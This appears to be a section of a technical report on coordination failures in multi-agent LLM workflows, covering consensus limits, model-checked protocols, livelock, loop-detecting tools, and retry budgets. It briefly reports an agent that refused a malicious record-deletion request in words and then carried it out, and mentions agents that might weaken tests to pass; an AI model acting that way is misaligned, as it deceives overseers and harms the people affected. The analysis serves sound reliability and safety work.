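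Some systems add a failure detector, a component that reports which agents it suspects have crashed. The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* suggests a simple version for agents on a shared machine: letting them list the running processes. If an agent's process has vanished, the agent is certainly gone. But according to a footnote in the post, a process can be running while its agent is stuck in an endless tool call or has abandoned the task. Recent output, such as new test results, is better evidence that an agent is still working, although an agent can also produce plenty of output without making progress.

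### The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson result

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that under certain assumptions no protocol can guarantee that a group reaches agreement. The problem is consensus on a single bit. Each of two or more processes starts with a 0 or a 1, and they exchange messages to settle on a common value. The assumptions are:

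- Each process follows deterministic rules.
- Processes can be arbitrarily slow and messages arbitrarily late. There are no synchronized clocks, so timeouts are unavailable, and no process can detect that another has died.
- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once to any process that keeps checking for messages, though perhaps out of order.
- At most one process may stop without warning. No process lies.

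A protocol must ensure that no two processes decide on different values. Both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, which excludes a protocol that always chooses 0. In every run that the assumptions allow, at least one process must eventually decide. The theorem states that no protocol meets all three requirements, because any protocol that meets the first two has at least one allowed run in which no process ever decides.

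The proof follows open states, meaning states from which either value could still win. It first shows that every protocol has an open starting state. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. If we moved from a start that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1 by changing one process's value at a time, at some point a single change would flip the outcome. But if that process stayed silent from the beginning, the others would have to decide without it, because it might be dead. They cannot see its value, so they would reach the same decision in both cases, which contradicts the supposition.

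A similar argument shows that the system can stay open. For any open state and any message waiting for delivery, some order of steps ends with the delivery of that message and leaves the state open. Otherwise the outcome would depend on the next step of one process, and the others could not decide correctly if that process went silent. An unlucky schedule can repeat this forever, so that every process gets its turns and every message is delivered, but the group never decides.

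No process crashes in that endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow it, because the processes then cannot wait for everybody. Fischer and colleagues conclude that every asynchronous protocol for committing a database transaction has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable process can make all the others wait indefinitely.

The theorem does not show how often such runs occur, and the paper that proves it says explicitly that the result doesn't make consensus unsolvable in practice. It suggests making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1, which randomized protocols can achieve. It also gives a protocol that always decides if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later. For Aegean, Ruan and colleagues make a timing assumption called partial synchrony, which means that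 after some unknown but finite time all messages arrive within a fixed delay.

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* applies the theorem to teams of coding agents. It argues that no such team, however intelligent, can guarantee both correct software and eventual agreement. The proof allows processes of unlimited complexity, so more intelligence doesn't help where the assumptions hold. But they often don't hold. Orchestrators have clocks and cut off slow calls, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. In many workflows the agents don't need to reach consensus, because one orchestrator or gate makes the decision. The post objects that a supervisor who merges conflicting changes has to throw away some work, which is a real drawback but doesn't make anyone wait forever.

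Agents can also fail to agree in settings where the theorem does not apply. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents tried to settle on one of their starting numbers. Messages travelled in fixed rounds, every agent saw every proposal, and no agent had a stake in which number won. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop or after 50 rounds. With no saboteurs present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement (67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B). Most failures were stalls, and agreement on an invalid number was rare. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might exist reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

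These are small models, and larger ones may do better. But a fixed rule, such as having every agent announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest, would have solved the honest version of this game at once. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports putting such rules in software. In its experiments, prompted agents also failed to reach agreements that were possible in theory. Wrapping a classical filtering algorithm around the agents restored agreement on networks where every agent could reach every other.

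### Searching a protocol for missing messages

Many strict waits are design errors that a program can find before any agent runs. In Xia and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and lists the agents, the shared resources and the channels between agents. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to pseudocode that translates into the specification language TLA+. Where an agent can choose between actions, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the PlusCal program includes both branches.

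A model checker called TLC then explores every branch and every order in which the agents could take their steps, within set limits. By default, each channel can hold at most three messages. If TLC reaches a forbidden state, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, known as a counterexample, and the model uses it to repair the protocol. This repeats until TLC finds nothing wrong.

On a benchmark of 48 tasks, 30 protocols (62.5%) passed on the first attempt and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed on the first attempt. All nine tasks with locks but no messages passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers, where the model correctly had the philosophers take forks in order. All 18 protocols that needed repair had channels. TLC found deadlocks in 20 of the 29 versions that needed repair.

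In seven of those deadlocks, an agent committed to waiting on one channel before the next message arrived, and the message came on another. The remedy is for the agent to watch both channels and choose a branch only once a message has arrived.

Six others came from a coordinator that counts. It expects $N$ messages, handles them and exits. Then a worker's tool call fails, the worker tries again and sends message $N+1$, which nobody will ever read. One of the hard tasks, the production of a survey paper, shows how such a stall spreads:

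1. Four researchers each send a data request to an analyst, who answers all four and exits.
2. The reviewer sends the fourth researcher's section back for revision.
3. The researcher sends a new data request and waits for figures that will never come.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor-in-chief waits for the reviewer's last approval.

TLC's counterexample for this case was 97 steps long. In this report's terms, the failure is a stall without a circular deadlock, because the chain of waiting agents ends at an agent that has left. Xia and colleagues call it a deadlock because TLC applies that word to any unfinished state where no agent can take a step. A timeout would have alerted the researcher but not brought the analyst back. The repaired protocol drops the count and keeps the analyst until every researcher is marked as finished. After a similar repair to the reviewer,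 TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

The researchers measured the effect on real runs using 15 tasks for which they had both a protocol that failed TLC and one that passed. Across 270 runs under the same runtime, deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed protocols and 14.1% with the verified ones. The gap was widest when they injected faults such as failing tools. This is good evidence that the repairs work, but all 15 tasks had a protocol that needed repair, so the average benefit over all 48 tasks would probably be smaller.

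The "verified" label also has limits here. TLC ran out of time in 5 of the 29 repair attempts. The researchers then lowered the message limit or simplified the retry rules in the model, but kept the original retries in the simulation where the agents ran. Retries trigger the $N+1$ error, so simplifying their rules in the model can prevent TLC from finding it. The paired test gave mixed results on these tasks.

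### Four ways of running the agents

Passing TLC guarantees nothing about an agent that ignores its instructions. Xia and colleagues therefore compared four runtimes, the software that carries out the agents' actions:

- The mediator handles all locks and messages on the agents' behalf, so they cannot break the coordination rules.
- The topology monitor lets agents act for themselves but rejects any message or lock request that the protocol's list of channels and resources doesn't allow. It does not check the order of steps.
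- In the prompt-only runtime, agents get the protocol as instructions and no such check.
- In the chat-only runtime, they share a chat room and have no locks or channels.

Each runtime completed 432 runs with GPT-5-mini, a third of them without injected faults.

| Runtime | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock | Average share of objectives met | Lock violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 0 |
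| Prompt-only | 69.7% | 21.1% | 86.2% | 8 |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% | 78.4% | 0 |
| Chat-only | 29.3% | 32.6% | 75.0% | 879 |

The mediator matched the monitor's clean record on lock safety and had the lowest rate of deadlock or livelock, but it fully completed little more than half as many runs. Deadlock rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a runtime. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, so it often left the last few objectives unfinished. At least 50.8% of its runs were incomplete but did not count as deadlock or livelock, compared with at least 9.7% for the monitor.

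The monitor's remaining deadlocks came from agents that took steps in the wrong order. A runtime that tracked each agent's position in the protocol could catch these, but the researchers haven't tested one. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator and by 30 to 36 points under the other two runtimes. This moved the mediator ahead of the prompt-only runtime, so strict enforcement seems to help more when agents are less capable.

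### The reviewer who always rejects

TLC can check liveness properties, but Xia and colleagues use it only for safety properties, which they take to include deadlock freedom. They leave out liveness because agent protocols often contain legitimate loops. For example, a reviewer may reject a draft any number of times, so a correct protocol would fail a check that every run ends. They add that deadlock freedom already covers the most dangerous failures, where no agent can act.

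The claim about unconditional termination is correct. The PlusCal programs assume weak fairness, which requires the reviewer to give a verdict but not to approve, so TLC would report the run in which every verdict is a rejection as a counterexample.

But termination is only one liveness property. A designer could instead require that every submission eventually gets a verdict:

$$\Box(\text{submitted} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{verdict})$$

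Here $\Box$ means "at every point in the run" and $\Diamond$ means "at that point or later". A reviewer who rejects forever satisfies this requirement. A researcher who waits for an analyst who has left violates the equivalent requirement for data requests. The deadlock check detects that stall only if every other agent is also stuck or finished. If another agent polled a build server forever, it could always take a step, so TLC would report no deadlock while the researcher waited.

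TLC can also check termination if the specification assumes strong fairness for approval, meaning that a reviewer with infinitely many chances to approve eventually does. Weak fairness isn't enough, because each rejection makes approval impossible until the next draft arrives. If TLC then found that every run ends, that reviewer's loop could hold up the workflow only by rejecting drafts forever. The assumption may be false for a language model that raises the same objection every time, but the check would still separate protocol faults from reviewer faults.

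Bounded liveness is a more direct answer to the objection. The bug-repair team has thirty minutes, so its reviewer can't be allowed to reject patches forever. Suppose the protocol allows three revisions, after which the reviewer must accept the patch or close the job as refused. "No fourth revision" is a safety property, which TLC can check with a counter. If every loop in the protocol has such a cap, no run can go on forever, and a protocol without deadlock must end as long as its agents keep taking steps. However, each counter multiplies the number of states TLC has to search, and TLC was already running out of time on some of the hard tasks.

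## Livelock, when agents keep working without progress

Suppose an analyst agent writes a sales forecast and a verifier agent checks it. The verifier objects that the forecast ignores seasonal effects, so the analyst adds them. The verifier then objects that the forecast is too complicated, so the analyst takes them out again. The agents are in a livelock. Both are busy, every message arrives and every step finishes, but the third draft is the same as the first. In a deadlock, the analyst would be waiting for the verifier's comments before writing, while the verifier waited for a draft to comment on. Neither would call a model, so the run would cost almost nothing while it hung.

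The methods for finding deadlocks and lost messages miss this failure because only one of the two agents is waiting at any moment, each call returns promptly, and one agent can always take a step.

A livelock can also get more expensive as it goes on. If each round adds $m$ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to a shared history, and the agents reread that history every round, then $n$ rounds require reading

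$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens per round, ten rounds require 55,000 tokens and a hundred require about five million.

### Progress measures

The shrinking quantity in a liveness proof is its progress measure, and in a loop it must fall with each round. Suppose the verifier has a fixed checklist, never reopens an item, and clears at least one item per round. Let $V_n$ be the number of open items after $n$ rounds. Since $V_n$ is a whole number that falls by at least one each time,

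$$0 \le V_n \le V_0 - n$$

and therefore $n \le V_0$. With twelve items on the checklist, the loop ends after at most twelve rounds.

The proof depends on using whole numbers. If the verifier instead estimated the forecast's error as 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, the estimate would fall every round without reaching zero. Mathematicians call an ordering well-founded if no sequence in it can decrease forever.

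A well-founded measure can allow some counts to rise. Suppose the analyst finishes a report one section at a time, and each new section attracts any number of comments, so the number of open comments goes up and down. Progress can still be measured by the pair (unfinished sections, open comments on the current section), if pairs are compared by their first number and the second is used only to break ties. A round lowers this pair if it finishes a section or resolves a comment without adding any. The first number can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls the second can fall only finitely many times. If every round lowers the pair, the loop must end, although the number of rounds can't be known in advance.

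Open-ended review rarely has such a measure. The verifier has no fixed list, so it may notice an old fault on its fifth reading, and each repair may introduce a new one. In the forecast example, every review leaves one open objection, so the count never falls. A quality score isn't much better, because a language model may score the same draft differently on two readings. The analyst can also reduce the count by deleting whatever the verifier objected to, which ends the loop but may ruin the report.

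The number of rounds left under a cap is always available as a measure, but it doesn't reflect the state of the draft. Two agents with a cap of fifty rounds can be in livelock for all fifty.

### Searching code for loops without a limit

Some workflows lack even a cap. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for these "infinite agentic loops" in source code without running it. An ordinary code search can find a `while` statement, but many agent loops don't contain one. In the LangGraph framework, for example, a developer registers functions as nodes and adds edges between them, so the loop appears only in the resulting graph.

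IAL-Scan works in five steps:

1. It translates the Python code and the framework calls into a common list of facts about loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits.
2. It links these facts into a graph of which step can lead to which. This includes links that exist only through the framework, such as one agent handing over to another.
3. It finds groups of steps in which every step can reach every other, since each such group is a possible loop. It keeps those that can repeat agent actions or costly calls, or make stored data grow, and drops common harmless types, such as a loop that reads results page by page.
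4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers the whole repeated path.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews the remaining candidates and may only discard them.

The fourth step matters because a limit may not cover the whole loop. If the analyst may make five tool calls per draft but nothing limits the number of drafts, the inner loop will stop but the outer one can continue indefinitely. IAL-Scan also doesn't count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output.

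Hou and colleagues illustrate this with Bisheng, an open-source project with a wrapper for models from the company Moonshot. The wrapper runs the model and checks why its output ended. If it ended with a web search call, the code adds the call and a tool message to the history and runs the model again. The loop ends only when the model stops making tool calls. The `break` statement exits only the inner loop over individual tool calls. The outer loop probably couldn't run forever, because the history would eventually exceed the amount of text the model can read, but the bill could be large by then.

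Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 repositories. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects and reported 74 of them after the language model's review. The researchers confirmed 68 of these 74 as failures, a precision of 91.9%. The confirmed failures were in 47 projects. The six false alarms were real loops, but each had a limit in a place the tool had not recognized.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
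|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The analyst and the verifier would most likely fall under multi-agent chat. A simpler case comes from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

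The figure of 47 in 6,549 projects, or 0.7%, can't be used to estimate how common livelock is. IAL-Scan looks for missing limits in the structure of the code, and Hou and colleagues exclude agents that only fail to make substantive progress. Two agents that repeat the same objections under an enforced cap of fifty turns would not count. On the other hand, the researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, which shows that a loop could run away but not how often it does.

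The tool also misses some loops of the kind it is designed to find. Hou and colleagues checked the extra alerts from two general language-model methods on the 264 projects and found seven more failures. They did not run these methods on the other 6,285 projects. The language model's review also gave different results in three runs on the same 340 candidates, retaining 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. Still, the study establishes that loops without an effective limit exist in real agent projects, across all eight frameworks it covers.

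### Workflow bugs and runaway incidents

In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 reports that developers had filed in the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning defects in how a workflow connects its steps. One of their six categories of bug, "stalled and runaway workflows", groups steps that can never start with loops that can never end. The 783 bugs span all six categories, so they are not all livelocks.

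Their tool, APSIS, also converts a workflow into a graph and searches it for patterns. Its rule for a runaway loop is, in simplified notation:

$$\text{runaway}(C) \Leftarrow \text{connected}(C) \wedge (|C| > 1 \vee \text{self-loop}(C)) \wedge \neg\,\text{bounded}(C)$$

Here $C$ is a largest possible group of steps that can all reach one another. In the paper's main example, a research step leads to an analysis step, then to a verification step, which always leads back to the analysis. LangGraph compiles this workflow without an error, even though no edge leads to its end.

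The definition of a "bounded" loop depends on the framework. In a visual builder, the loop must contain a dedicated loop component. In frameworks where components pass data to each other, the loop only needs a path out. A loop whose verifier could approve but never does still has such a path, so this kind of livelock would probably pass the check.

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows, each paired with its repaired version. APSIS flagged 84% of the buggy workflows (recall), and 91% of the workflows it flagged were buggy (precision). The frameworks' own checks caught none of the 135. For stalled and runaway workflows, recall was 81% and precision 94%. When the researchers restricted APSIS to rules about the shape of the graph, recall in this category fell to 24%. The removed rules cover details such as which inputs a step needs before it can start, so the drop suggests that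 many bugs in the category were steps that never started and fewer were endless loops.

The precision figure would probably be lower in everyday use, because half of the test workflows were buggy by design. APSIS raised a warning on 8% of the repaired workflows. If only one workflow in twenty had a bug, the same error rates would give a precision of

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.84}{0.05 \times 0.84 + 0.95 \times 0.08} \approx 0.36$$

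so nearly two thirds of the warnings would be false alarms. That may still be acceptable for a check that takes less than a second.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, and the maintainers fixed or confirmed all of them. Five belong to the stalled-and-runaway category. In two of these five, the code contained a limit that did not work. One project counted sub-agent failures, but the counter went back to zero each time the program wrapped the sub-agent again, so it never reached its cap. The other had a step limit in a part of the workflow that no run could reach.

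Chen and colleagues, citing a test report by Answer.AI and an article in The Register, report that Devin, a coding agent, looped for over a day on a deployment task it couldn't complete. They also report that an analysis-verification loop ran up an API bill of $47,000, where a bounded run should have cost about $50. Their source is a post on dev.to, where anyone can publish, so the amount is best treated as unconfirmed. The code they print for this incident doesn't fully explain it, because LangGraph limits the number of steps in a run, and a loop like this would normally stop with an error unless somebody had set the limit very high.

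### How often agents repeat themselves

Records of actual runs show what agents did, not just which loops their source code allows. The best-known early count comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted the failures in about 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, a taxonomy they called MAST. According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the most common type was step repetition, at 15.7%, while agents were unaware that they should stop in 12.4% of failures.

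The 14 percentages in Meiklejohn's summary add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The 15.7% figure therefore doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs got stuck in a loop, and a run can also repeat a step and still finish. The same list includes premature termination, at 6.2%, so telling agents to stop sooner could reduce repetition but make premature termination more common. These figures describe frameworks and models from 2025 or earlier, and current systems may behave quite differently.

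Later taxonomies also identify causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from the research literature. When an agent keeps repeating a failed tool call, the paper attributes the failure to the agent's self-regulation if the agent is ignoring the error message, and to the outside service if the request is valid but the service is down. Better recovery logic may help in the first case but won't bring the service back in the second.

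By Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types that MAST does not include, many of them problems with tools and outside services. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. Self-regulation accounts for 11.6% of the GitHub failures and 12.6% of those from the literature, but it covers monitoring and recovery in general, not only loops. Li and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure prevalence, partly because they searched GitHub for words such as "loop" and "timeout", which makes reports of such failures more likely to appear in the sample.

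Some loops originate in the framework, not the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 repositories and placed 38 of them in a category called "agent lifecycle and state", which includes faulty termination logic, scheduling and delegation. In one case, the AutoGen framework failed to stop an agent because its termination logic was wrong. Changing the agent's prompt would not reliably fix a fault like that.

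### Recomputing a finished answer

A single agent can livelock. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave an agent a file of financial data and asked for the average profit. In one recorded run, the agent computed the correct value within the first few turns. It then kept rerunning the same code and rereading the same file, getting the same answer, until it reached the ten-turn limit, although nobody had rejected the answer or asked for another one.

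Yu and colleagues call this "operational hallucination", meaning that the agent's actions fit its own reasoning but not the actual state of the task. They say the term describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent holds false beliefs. They argue that it happens because a typical agent tracks its progress only through the growing text of the conversation. No separate record marks the task as complete, so the agent may make another call despite the result of the last one. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by adding such a record and checking whether the repetition stops.

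The researchers flagged a run as a livelock if it contained three or more identical tool calls in a row. They tested seven models on four tasks: the profit calculation, two ethical dilemmas and a malicious request to delete a patient's record. When the agents went straight from a brief plan to using tools, the researchers flagged 9 of 28 runs. Three of these were GPT-4o runs, on the dilemmas and the malicious request. Llama-3.1 was the only model flagged on the profit calculation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B were never flagged.

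Each model ran each task only once, so these numbers are evidence that the failure occurs but don't give a reliable rate for any model. All seven models are also several generations old. Yu and colleagues propose a supervising program that would track the state of the task and stop repetitive runs, but its loop detection remains untested because their replay test covers only runs in which an agent refused a request in words and then acted on it anyway.

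### Detecting repetition at runtime

The rule of three identical calls is attractive as a live alarm because it is cheap and needs no knowledge of the task. Its weaknesses become clear when we apply it to some invented runs:

| Run | Three identical calls in a row? | Progress? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent recomputes an average it already has | Yes | No | Correct alarm |
| A tester asks a build server every minute whether a 20-minute build is done | Yes | Yes | False alarm |
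| An analyst and a verifier exchange the same objection in new words | No | No | Missed livelock |
| An agent alternates between reading a file and recomputing its average | No | No | Missed livelock |

The tester is polling, which means asking repeatedly until something changes. The rule would stop it after the third request, with most of the build still to run. Comparing the server's replies as well wouldn't help, because "still running" is the same reply each time. The designer could raise the threshold to 25 calls, but then an agent with a limit of ten turns could never trigger the alarm. Exempting the polling tool would avoid the false alarm, but if the build server crashed and kept reporting "still running", the tester would poll it forever. A better solution is to have the agent declare that it is waiting and to give the wait its own deadline.

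Reworded repetition is harder to catch. A detector could measure how similar two messages are in meaning, but two valid objections to the same paragraph may look alike. Searching for alternating actions has a similar drawback, because a programmer who alternates between editing and testing is working normally. Loosening the rule catches more livelocks but also interrupts more healthy runs. None of Yu and colleagues' four tasks requires polling, and they don't test their rule on reworded calls, so their study can't show how often it would interrupt healthy runs or miss livelocks.

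Comparing the work itself avoids some of these problems. In the forecast example, the third draft is identical to the first, and a program can detect this however the verifier phrases its objections. The comparison would not catch an analyst that rewords the same flawed forecast each time.

If the task has a usable measure, such as the number of failing tests, the orchestrator can stop a run that has not improved on its best result for $k$ rounds in a row. This permits temporary setbacks, which a strict progress measure would not. It also guarantees an end. If $V_0$ tests fail at the start, the run can improve on its best result at most $V_0$ times, and each improvement takes at most $k$ rounds, so

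$$\text{rounds} \le k\,V_0$$

With twelve failing tests and $k = 3$, the run stops after at most 36 rounds. It may stop too early if a difficult bug takes four rounds to fix. The agents must not be able to delete or weaken the tests. Open-ended review has no such count, but a spending cap can at least stop an endless loop.

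## Retry budgets and how they run out

A cap that stops an endless loop can also stop a workflow that needed only one more attempt. Designers can set such limits in four units:

- Attempts: how many times the workflow may try the same step.
- Steps: how many model replies or tool calls an agent may make, whatever their purpose.
- Time: how long the work may take, including time spent waiting.
- Money or tokens: how much the model calls may cost.

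A retry budget can be measured in attempts, time, steps or money, and a limit on any one of these fails to stop some failures that the others would. A tool call that hangs uses one attempt and costs almost nothing, but it can take up all of the bug-repair team's thirty minutes. An agent that repeats a failed search every second makes 1,800 calls before it reaches the same time limit. Two agents that reread a growing history may reach a cost limit long before a step limit. Most workflows therefore need several limits, and a run ends when it reaches any one of them.

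The scope of a retry budget also matters. If each of six steps has its own three attempts, a step that succeeds on its first attempt leaves two that a harder step can't use. A single budget of eighteen attempts for the whole workflow makes those attempts available to any step, but one blocked step can then use all eighteen. If several workflows share a budget, a blocked step in one can use up attempts the others need.

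### Caps as safety properties

"Never spend more than $B$" is a safety property, and an orchestrator can enforce it by refusing any call that might not fit. Let $s$ be the amount already spent, $r$ the amount set aside for calls still running, and $c$ the most the next call could cost. The call may start only if

$$s + r + c \le B$$

The term $r$ matters when agents work in parallel. If ten agents each see $5 left in a shared budget and each start a $4 call, together they spend $40.

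Reserving part of a shared budget before each purchase enforces the limit more reliably than checking losses afterward. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that share a $250,000 limit on irreversible losses. When the software reserved part of the budget before each purchase, losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. When a "circuit breaker" instead halted the agents once observed losses reached the limit, losses exceeded it by 3% on average, even with instant information. When the information arrived fifty ticks late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

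An orchestrator that enforces its retry budget has to let the workflow stall when the next call would exceed that budget, even if the call would have completed the job.

### What extra attempts achieve

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

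A step that succeeds with probability $p = 0.7$ on each attempt succeeds within three attempts with probability $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$. A workflow of six such steps, all of which must pass, succeeds with probability $0.973^6 \approx 0.849$. Without retries, it would succeed with probability $0.7^6 \approx 0.118$.

But some steps are impossible as specified, for instance because the agent lacks permission to edit the required file. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being impossible, it passes with probability $0.9 \times 0.973 = 0.8757$, and all six pass with probability $0.8757^6 \approx 0.451$. Unlimited retries would raise this only to $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$.

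| Attempts per step | All six pass, every step possible | All six pass, 10% chance that a step is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 50.6% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 52.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 53.1% |

Impossible steps also take up a disproportionate share of the budget because they always exhaust their attempts. With a cap of ten, a possible step needs 1.43 attempts on average, while an impossible one uses all ten. The impossible steps are a tenth of the total but use about 44% of the attempts.

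Using an average success rate in the formula overstates the benefit of retrying, even when every step is possible, because attempts at the same step are rarely independent. An agent that misreads an instruction once will probably misread it again. Suppose each step is equally likely to be easy ($p = 0.95$) or hard ($p = 0.45$). The average is still 0.7, but with three attempts per step, all six steps pass in only 59.4% of runs, compared with the 84.9% the formula gives. Retries mostly go to hard steps, where each attempt is less likely to work.

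### Transient and persistent failures

A transient failure clears by itself, like a dropped connection. A persistent failure remains until somebody changes something. Retrying helps only with transient failures, but an agent often can't tell at first which it faces. In the example above, the probability that a step is impossible after $j$ failures is, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^j}$$

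| Failures so far | Chance that the step is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 27.0% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 4.8% |

With these numbers, a cap of three attempts is reasonable, since a fourth would succeed less than one time in seven. If only 1% of steps were impossible, a fourth attempt would succeed about half the time and would often be worthwhile.

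The content of an error can show whether to keep retrying sooner than the number of errors can. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks that the researchers had deliberately blocked. Its scoring rules treat a single "read-only file system" error as enough evidence of a persistent barrier. They require three connection errors in a row to conclude that the agent's sandbox (its isolated working environment) is gone for good, because the paper's transient version of this fault produces the same error twice and then clears. An orchestrator that applied one retry limit to both errors would waste attempts on the file system or give up too early on the connection.

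### Nested retries

Several layers of a workflow may retry the same call without knowing about each other. Suppose the bug-repair team's software library tries each call to the test service three times. The tester agent makes three attempts at running the tests, and the orchestrator starts the tester up to three times. A service that is down then receives

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

calls, although no layer has exceeded its limit of three. If "three" in each configuration file means three retries after the first attempt, the total is $4^3 = 64$. With a timeout of five minutes per call, 27 calls would take 135 minutes, and the library's first three already use half of the team's thirty.

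The extra calls add little even where retries help. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.7$, at least one of three attempts succeeds 97.3% of the time, so allowing 27 attempts can raise the success rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. When a failure is persistent, 27 attempts use nine times as many calls as three.

One remedy is to retry in a single layer and have the others pass the error up. The lowest layer, the library, can repeat just the failed call, while a restart by the orchestrator repeats everything the tester has done. But the library has no information about the task, so it can't determine whether the call is still worth making. Another remedy is to send the remaining budget along with each request, so that all layers share it. In either case, the error message needs to reach the agent unchanged, because it may show that the failure is persistent.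 Some calls shouldn't be repeated automatically, such as a payment that timed out but may have gone through.

### Backoff against a deadline

Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, typically twice as long as the last time. It gives an overloaded service time to recover, and it makes attempts less likely to fail for the same reason. But the delays add up quickly. If the first delay is $d$, the total waiting time before attempt $k$ is

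$$d + 2d + \dots + 2^{k-2}d = d\,(2^{k-1}-1)$$

If the first delay is one minute and each later delay is double the one before, an agent waits a total of 15 minutes before its fifth attempt and 31 minutes before its sixth. The bug-repair team could set a cap of ten attempts, but an agent could make at most five before the team's thirty-minute deadline.

If each attempt fails after two minutes and the delays between attempts are one, two, four and eight minutes, the five attempts start at minutes 0, 3, 7, 13 and 23. If the service recovers at minute 14, the agent won't try it again until nine minutes later. Limiting each delay to four minutes would move the fifth attempt to minute 19 and leave room for a sixth at minute 25.

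Even an attempt that ends before the deadline may start too late to be useful. If the tests take two minutes and the review takes eight, the last useful attempt has to start by minute 20. An orchestrator can check this before it waits:

$$\text{now} + \text{delay} + \text{attempt} + \text{remaining steps} \le \text{deadline}$$

When the fourth attempt fails at minute 15, the scheduled delay of eight minutes breaks this condition. The orchestrator can shorten the delay to five minutes or less, or ask a person for help while there is still time to act on the answer. If it follows the schedule, the workflow will miss its deadline even if the tests pass at minute 25.

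### Counters that reset inside the loop

A retry limit has no effect if its counter resets on every pass through the loop. This can easily happen in the robot controllers described in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026). Software generates each controller from a logical specification. The controller activates one capability at a time, such as moving the robot or opening a door, and selects the next based on whether the last one succeeded.

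The researchers' auditing tool can check a limit on failures, but only for immediate consecutive retries. The count restarts when a different capability runs in between. In one of their simulated delivery tasks, the controller responds to a failed attempt to open something by writing a log entry, and then tries again. Writing a log entry is itself a capability, so a limit of three consecutive failures would never take effect:

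| Event | Consecutive failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fails | 1 | 1 |
| Controller logs the failure | 0 | 1 |
| Opening fails | 1 | 2 |
| Controller logs the failure | 0 | 2 |
| Opening fails | 1 | 3 |

This follows from the counting rule and is not something the researchers observed, because none of the configurations they evaluated set a finite limit.

The log entry also defeats one of the fairness assumptions they examined, which in simplified notation reads:

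$$\Box\Diamond(\text{active} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{completed})$$

Here $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". The assumption should rule out a capability that fails forever. But whenever the controller writes the log, the capability is inactive and the if-then statement is trivially true, so a capability that fails every time satisfies the assumption.

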